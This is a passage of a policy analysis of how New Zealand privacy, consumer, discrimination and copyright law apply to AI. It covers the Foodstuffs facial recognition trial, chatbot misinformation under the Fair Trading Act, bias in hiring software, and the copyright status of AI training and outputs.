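Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* gives a higher figure, saying that the company was right over 98% of the time. This makes sense only if the errors counted are mistaken approaches. Staff approached someone after about half of the alerts. Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, counted nine cases in which they approached the wrong person, and attributed all nine to human error. Staff asked two of those people to leave.

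The true number may be higher. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, Sagen quotes the inquiry report's estimate of up to 13 cases in which staff did not check a match properly or found that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the stores' notes did not make clear whether the match was correct, whether staff had approached the person, or both. Sagen counts all 117 as potential failures. Some of the 104 were probably correct matches with poor notes, but neither Foodstuffs nor the Commissioner can say how many.

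Warner reports that one of the people misidentified was a Māori mother, whom staff mistook for a thief in front of her two teenage children. She took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. The Commissioner had worried about such errors because developers had not trained the software on New Zealand's population. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), a summary of the findings, he said he could not be completely confident that the software had overcome bias against Māori and Pacific people. He also asked Foodstuffs to start monitoring how skin tone affected accuracy.

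Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 incidents. It attributed around half of the reduction to staff intervening and the rest to deterrence. The Commissioner accepted that the technology had made a clear difference, especially to serious violence. The estimate is uncertain because Foodstuffs did not assign stores at random and incident reporting at the comparison stores became less reliable. Sagen points out that the trial did not show whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. This matters more now that the Code requires organisations to consider alternatives such as extra security guards.

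On 4 June 2025 the Commissioner found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He considered scanning every visitor a serious intrusion, but found that the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. That judgement seems reasonable, because the trial was unusually careful. He limited the finding to the trial and wanted improvements before Foodstuffs used the system permanently or in more stores.

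### Facial recognition spreads

Other retailers have followed. Foodstuffs South Island cited the North Island results when it assessed whether its own trial was proportionate, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026) reports that the hardware chain Bunnings was using facial recognition in 32 North Island stores by June 2026. In December, Woolworths said it was testing the technology in two Auckland supermarkets after weapons incidents at its stores nationwide rose 360% in four years, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026).

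Woolworths has to follow the Code from the first day of its trial, but it does not need the Commissioner's approval, and the Code does not require it to publish its proportionality assessment. Shoppers must rely largely on the company's own judgement unless the Commissioner investigates. Few will know enough to complain. Even in the well-publicised Foodstuffs trial, Sagen notes, only 67% of the customers surveyed knew their store was using facial recognition.

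### Automated decisions and the Australian comparison

Outside biometrics, the largest gap is that the Privacy Act gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision or to have a person reconsider it. A rejected borrower can ask a bank for the personal information it holds about them, probably including a credit score, and can ask it to correct mistakes, but the bank does not have to explain how its model produced the score. The borrower could argue that the score was misleading and so breached IPP 8, but would struggle to prove it without knowing how the model worked.

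From 10 December 2026, Australia deals with part of this problem by requiring privacy policies to disclose automated decisions. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a significant decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one, such as scoring applicants for a manager. The policy must describe the kinds of decisions and information involved.

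Australia's disclosure duty does not require an organisation to tell a particular applicant that software rejected them, to explain the result or to reconsider it. The disclosure appears in a privacy policy, which few people read, though journalists, unions and regulators can. Australia also exempts most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less, so New Zealand's Privacy Act covers many small landlords and employers that Australia's does not. New Zealand could copy the disclosure duty without an AI Act and apply it more widely.

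The Privacy Act is weaker on harms to groups than on harms to individuals. Suppose a power company uses software to find that people in one suburb tend to pay late, then asks everyone there for a deposit. The information about each customer may be accurate, and the harm to each may be small. Most claims under the Act require proof that a breach harmed the person complaining, for example through financial loss or significant humiliation. Discrimination law may be more useful if the suburb's residents mostly belong to one ethnic group.

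The Act can apply to overseas developers that provide AI tools in New Zealand, but a complaint about a local user is usually more practical. It can also be unclear which of the two is responsible. *Third-Party providers should be held liable for data breaches* (McBeth, 2026) reports that after hackers stole health information about more than 99,000 people from the patient portal Manage My Health in December 2025, the Commissioner recommended making outside providers liable for security failures when they hold data for another agency. Such liability would matter for AI too, since many businesses send personal information to an outside AI supplier.

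### Weak penalties and slow reform

A company that breaches a privacy principle faces no civil penalty. The largest fine under the Act is $10,000, and it applies only to certain offences, such as failing to report a serious data breach. The Commissioner can issue a compliance notice ordering an organisation to fix a problem, but ignoring one does not lead to a civil penalty either, according to Buddle Findlay's *The OPC's Phase 1 Inquiry*. The Tribunal can award damages to people who bring claims, but most people affected by a faulty AI system never will. In Australia, penalties for serious breaches can be A$50 million or more.

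The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) asks for four changes:

- a right to have organisations delete personal information
- much stronger penalties
- a duty on organisations to show how they comply
- stronger protections for people affected by automated decisions

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Briefing to the Incoming Minister of Justice* had already recommended penalties and stronger rules on automated decisions in December 2023, soon after the coalition took office. The Privacy Commissioner said in *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* (2026), dated 25 November, that compliance "remains too low". In a survey by his office that year, 73% of New Zealanders supported large court-ordered fines for serious breaches and 70% supported a power to audit organisations. Audits would be especially useful for AI because they could find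 problems that the people affected cannot see.

After several large data breaches in early 2026, the government used its cyber security action plan to ask the Ministry of Justice for advice on options including civil penalties under the Privacy Act, according to IAPP's *Calls to strengthen New Zealand's Privacy Act grow*. In June, the Green Party's *Bigger fines needed for companies that breach privacy* (2026) proposed civil penalties for serious breaches. The maximum for a company would be $10 million, three times its commercial gain from the breach, or 10% of its turnover.

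The ministry's task is to find ways to encourage organisations to protect personal information from cyber threats, which mainly concerns the security principle. If penalties covered only security failures, a company could pay millions after a hack but face no penalty for rejecting thousands of applicants because of false AI answers.

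## Consumer, discrimination and copyright law applied to AI

The Fair Trading Act 1986, a consumer law, is the government's strongest example of an old statute that works for AI. Its fines are much larger than the Privacy Act's, and the Commerce Commission regularly takes businesses to court under it. Discrimination law covers AI just as clearly but is much harder to use, and copyright law leaves basic questions about AI unanswered.

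### The Fair Trading Act

The Act applies to conduct "in trade", which includes almost everything a business does to sell goods or services but not private conduct. Overseas companies must also comply if they carry on business in New Zealand and the conduct relates to sales there. Four sections in New Zealand Legislation's *Fair Trading Act 1986* (1986) matter most for AI:

| Section | What it forbids | Possible AI example | Maximum fine for a company |
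|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Unconscionable conduct | A sales bot that keeps calling a confused customer | $600,000 |
| 9 | Conduct that misleads or is likely to mislead | AI images that make a foreign website look like a local shop | None |
| 12A | Claims about products made without reasonable grounds | An AI-written label saying "free range" that nobody checked | $600,000 |
| 13 | False or misleading statements on listed subjects, such as price, endorsements and refund rights | A chatbot that denies a customer's right to a refund | $600,000 |

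Nobody has to prove that the business meant to mislead. Section 9 carries no fine, but a person who loses money through a breach can sue. Only the Commission can enforce section 12A, so a customer or competitor has to show that a claim was misleading, not just that the business had no evidence for it.

### A chatbot that denies a refund

Suppose a $1,200 washing machine breaks beyond repair 14 months after it was bought. The buyer asks the shop's chatbot for a refund, and it replies that the one-year warranty has expired and she has no other rights. The second claim is probably false. Under the Consumer Guarantees Act 1993, goods must last a reasonable time whatever the shop's warranty says, and a buyer can usually reject them and get her money back if the fault is serious.

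The chatbot's answer is a false statement about a legal remedy, which section 13 forbids. To get compensation, she must prove what the chatbot told her and that she lost money because of it, so a screenshot would help a lot. She has three years to claim from when she discovered the loss, or should have, and can go to the Disputes Tribunal, which hears small claims without lawyers. Since January 2026, the Tribunal can award up to $60,000 under the Act. The shop cannot use a website term excluding the Act to avoid liability to a consumer. A prominent warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might help the shop argue that she was not misled, unless she had good reason to trust the answer.

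New Zealand courts do not appear to have decided a case about a business's liability for wrong information from its chatbot. The Commerce Commission's presentation *Navigating the rise of AI* (2025) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline then refused him a partial refund. The tribunal awarded him damages. According to the presentation, it found the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

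*Moffatt* is not binding in New Zealand. The airline in that case was liable for negligence because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A New Zealand customer should have an easier case, because the Fair Trading Act does not require proof of carelessness.

Carelessness matters more if the Commerce Commission prosecutes a business under the Fair Trading Act, because the business has a defence if it proves that the breach was due to a reasonable mistake or to reasonable reliance on information from another person. A shop might argue that it relied on information from its chatbot's supplier. This argument seems weak if the shop never tested the chatbot, and it fails if the supplier was acting as the shop's agent. The defence therefore gives businesses a reason to test chatbots and keep records, even though the Act does not require either.

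### The Commerce Commission's guidance

The Commission recommends both steps in the AI guidance it published on 18 November 2026. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that a business is responsible for the AI tools it uses, including those it bought from an outside supplier. AI output is not necessarily evidence that a claim is true. The Commission also warns against fake reviews and endorsements, and against "AI washing", or exaggerating how much AI a product uses or what it can do.

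The guidance creates no new law, but it is more useful than the one-line entry on the Fair Trading Act in MBIE's guidance for businesses. It also covers the Commerce Act 1986, whose ban on price fixing applies even if competitors coordinate their prices through software.

### Fines and enforcement

The Commission has already brought a case similar to the washing machine example, but with human staff. In August 2026 the District Court fined The TV Shop $1,104,000 for several kinds of misleading conduct. According to Simpson Grierson's *Competition and consumer law update August 2026* (2026), the company told customers that its own warranties and policies governed their rights and that remedies under the Consumer Guarantees Act were unavailable. It also directed staff to post more than 473 positive reviews without saying who employed them.

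The maximum fines under section 40 are $200,000 for an individual and $600,000 for a company, for each offence. But if a company commits similar offences under the same provision at about the same time, the total cannot exceed the maximum for one. A chatbot can give thousands of customers the same wrong answer in a week, and the company might still face a fine of no more than $600,000, which a large retailer could easily afford.

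Ministers have proposed much higher penalties. Under the Fair Trading Amendment Bill, introduced in May 2026, the maximum for most breaches by a company would be $5 million, three times its gain from the breach, or the value of the transactions involved, whichever is greatest, according to MBIE's *Fair Trading Act changes*. Most breaches would also become civil matters, so the Commission would have to prove them on the balance of probabilities rather than to the higher criminal standard (RNZ, 2025).

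The Commerce Commission had expected the Fair Trading Act changes to take effect by late 2026, according to its *Stronger Fair Trading Act a win for consumers and rule-abiding businesses*. The bill was before a select committee in June and may have lapsed at the election. The changes were apparently not in force by 18 November, when the Commission's AI guidance still listed the old maximum penalties.

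### Manipulation and unfair pressure

It is less clear how the Act applies to AI that manipulates people without telling them anything false. The Commission worries about "dark patterns", website designs that push people into choices they do not want, such as those that make subscriptions very hard to cancel. It warns that generative AI often reproduces these designs because they are common in its training data. AI can also use what a company knows about a customer to choose the message and moment most likely to make them buy.

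The ban on unconscionable conduct, in force since August 2022, could cover the worst cases. A court can consider whether the business used unfair pressure and whether the customer could protect their own interests. It does not need to identify a particular victim, which suits software that treats thousands of people the same way. But the standard is high. In its first two cases, the Commission alleged a "substantial departure" from accepted business standards, according to *Unconscionable Conduct* (Massey and Hernon, 2026).

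The first conviction came in February 2026, when a court fined Tech Vault $60,000 for repeated sales calls to an elderly woman with dementia. The company blamed two sales agents, but the court also found serious failures in its systems, such as leaving her on calling lists despite warnings. A company would probably find it even harder to blame someone else if it had let an AI agent make the calls.

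Bans on misleading and unconscionable conduct leave a gap for unfair practices that are neither. The Commerce Commission's *Q&As*, from a July 2025 webinar, describe an Australian plan to fill this gap by banning unfair trading practices. The advocacy group Consumer NZ wants a similar ban in New Zealand, according to interest.co.nz's *Consumer NZ calls for prohibition of unfair trading practices like hidden fees*. Such a ban would not need to mention AI, so ministers could support it without giving up their reliance on existing law.

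The Commission considers current law capable of dealing with many of the consumer harms from AI. It also notes that the Fair Trading Act, unlike many newer digital laws, deals with conduct after it has occurred. However, a court can prohibit likely conduct before it happens. Someone would still have to learn about the conduct and apply for the order, and outsiders rarely know what a chatbot will say before a shop starts using it.

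### Discrimination by hiring software

Strydom (2026) points out in *What the Commerce Commission's Guidance Means for Employers* that the guidance does not mention employees. The Fair Trading Act does forbid misleading people about a job, such as its pay or whether it exists. But an employer that honestly advertises a job and then uses biased software to choose candidates does not mislead anyone. Rejected applicants therefore have to rely mainly on the Human Rights Act 1993.

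The Human Rights Act forbids discrimination in areas such as employment, housing, and the supply of goods and services. It covers 13 grounds:

- sex, including pregnancy
- marital status, family status and sexual orientation
- religious belief, ethical belief and political opinion
- colour, race, and ethnic or national origins
- disability
- age
- employment status, which means being unemployed or receiving certain state payments

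Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of one of these grounds. An employer that sets its software to reject anyone over 60 or anyone unemployed would probably break the law, unless an exception applied. A rejected applicant would have to show that they were qualified for the job and that the ground was a real factor in the decision.

AI is more likely to cause indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule or practice disadvantages a protected group. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to a company, all of them qualified. Its software marks down long gaps in work history, and more of the women have taken time off to raise children. The results, which are invented for this example, are:

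| Group | Applicants | Passed to interview | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Women | 100 | 30 | 30% |

A rejected woman would have to show that the software's scoring disadvantaged women and that it affected her, but not that anyone intended this. The Act sets no pass-rate gap at which a practice becomes discriminatory, but a difference this large would be strong evidence. If only ten men and ten women had applied, and six men and three women had passed, the difference could easily be due to chance.

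The company would then have to establish a "good reason" for the practice, a term the Act does not define. It might show that people with long gaps do worse in this job and that no fairer test would work as well. Evidence that the software accurately predicts whom the company used to hire should not be enough, because the company's managers may have had the same bias.

The law is reasonably clear, but the rejected applicant would probably never get to use it. Even if she learns that software rejected her and gets her own score through a privacy request, she needs the results for the other 299 applicants to prove indirect discrimination. The company may not have compared men's and women's results, and an overseas supplier may hold the figures. The Human Rights Review Tribunal can order the company to produce documents, but only after she has brought a claim.

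Claimants can use the Human Rights Commission's free mediation, and a separate public office can provide a free lawyer for some cases. The Tribunal can award up to $350,000 in damages, order an employer to stop a practice and require it to adopt a new policy. It cannot fine the employer, so a company may have to pay only the few people who sue, as with privacy breaches.

The Human Rights Commission can start an inquiry without a complaint. It could ask large employers for their hiring software's pass rates by sex, age and ethnicity, which would help far more than further general guidance on responsible AI. It does not appear to have done this or to have published detailed guidance on hiring software. No New Zealand case on discrimination by AI appears to have been decided, although a Māori mother whom supermarket staff misidentified after a facial recognition alert has brought a claim.

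The Act does not cover every unfair decision. Poverty, address and criminal record are not prohibited grounds, so a lender may use them unless doing so disadvantages a protected group without good reason. For government decisions about benefits or policing, a different test allows discrimination only if the government can justify it in a free and democratic society.

### Does training a model infringe copyright?

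A copyright owner who objects to AI training must show that the developer copied all or a substantial part of a work without permission. Copying is fairly easy to show, because the Copyright Act 1994 defines it to include storing a work in any digital format, and developers normally download books, articles and images before training on them. But an owner may not know which works a developer used, and New Zealand law does not require the developer to disclose them.

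The developer would then need a licence or an exception. New Zealand's "fair dealing" exceptions cover only criticism, review, news reporting, research and private study, so they are narrower than the "fair use" defence in the United States. Only the research exception is likely to help a developer, and the Act does not exclude commercial research. But a court must consider whether the work was available to buy and how the copying affects its market, and the exception allows only one copy on any one occasion. A university training a small model for a study has a reasonable argument that the exception applies, but a company that copies millions of whole books to build a commercial product probably does not.

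Another exception covers temporary copies made as part of a technical process. It is unlikely to cover a stored training collection, because it applies only to copies that are transient and have no economic significance of their own. No New Zealand court appears to have ruled on any of these points, so a local developer who trains on copyright works without a licence takes a real legal risk.

### Training overseas

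Foreign developers face much less risk under New Zealand law, because the Copyright Act gives owners control only over acts done in New Zealand. If an American company copies a New Zealand novel onto a server in Virginia, the author normally has to rely on American law.

Courts can apply existing copyright law to AI. In 2025 an American judge held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. New Zealand authors could benefit only if their books met the settlement's conditions, including timely registration with the US Copyright Office, which New Zealand law does not require.

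A copyright owner could also argue that the finished model is itself an infringing copy when someone imports it into New Zealand. The High Court in London rejected a similar argument in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025, finding that the image model did not store copies of Getty's photographs. The same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. New Zealand judges often look to English decisions, but they could distinguish the London case if a model can reproduce long passages of a book.

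The Copyright Act restricts a small Wellington company that trains a model on local newspapers more than it restricts the foreign companies that supply most of the AI used in New Zealand. This seems like a poor result for creators and local developers.

### Who owns what AI produces?

Unlike many countries, New Zealand has a rule for copyright in "computer-generated" works, meaning works that have no human author. The Copyright Act 1994 protects these works and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them as the author. Copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made.

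Parliament wrote this rule long before modern generative AI, and it does not clearly favour either the user or the developer. When a designer asks a chatbot for a logo, she arranges for that particular image, but the developer built and runs the system that makes it. The designer seems the better candidate, and the developer's terms of service often give her whatever rights the developer has. If she made the logo for her employer, the employer will usually expect to own it. She may also count as an ordinary human author if she edited the image heavily or controlled its details.

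It is also unclear how an AI-generated work can meet copyright's requirement of originality. Courts usually ask whether the author used some skill and labour, a test that doesn't suit a work without a human author. A business that depends on owning a logo or software would be safer having a person do a substantial part of the work and keeping a record of that person's contribution.

AI output can also infringe copyright. If a chatbot reproduces a substantial part of a New Zealand song and a business publishes that output on its website, the copyright owner can sue the business in New Zealand, regardless of where the developer trained the model. The owner can seek damages or the business's profits from the infringement, and an order to stop it. Copyright does not protect styles or ideas, so an illustrator usually has no claim over a new picture that only looks like her work.

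### Creators, developers and reform

Creators' organisations generally want developers to ask permission, pay for the works they use and disclose their training data. They argue that AI companies are using their members' work to build products that compete with those members. AI developers reply that models learn patterns from works and do not normally reproduce them, and that getting a licence from every owner would be impractical. OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee in 2024 that it could not train leading models without copyright material. If so, that supports an efficient licensing system as much as it supports free use.

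MBIE raised data mining and AI in a 2018 issues paper for a review of the Copyright Act. The review does not appear to have changed the law on AI training. The prospects of Labour's promised copyright framework depend on the talks to form a government.

Other countries disagree about whether copyright law should allow AI training, so New Zealand gains little by waiting to follow them. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions that allow it. The EU allows commercial data mining unless the copyright owner opts out, while Australia's government ruled out a similar exception in October 2025. In New Zealand, either an exception or a duty to pay for works used in training would mainly affect developers who train models there.

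A disclosure rule could reach further if it applied to any company offering a model in New Zealand. The EU already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, wherever they did the training. New Zealand creators can read those summaries, but the summaries may not be detailed enough to show whether a developer copied a particular book.
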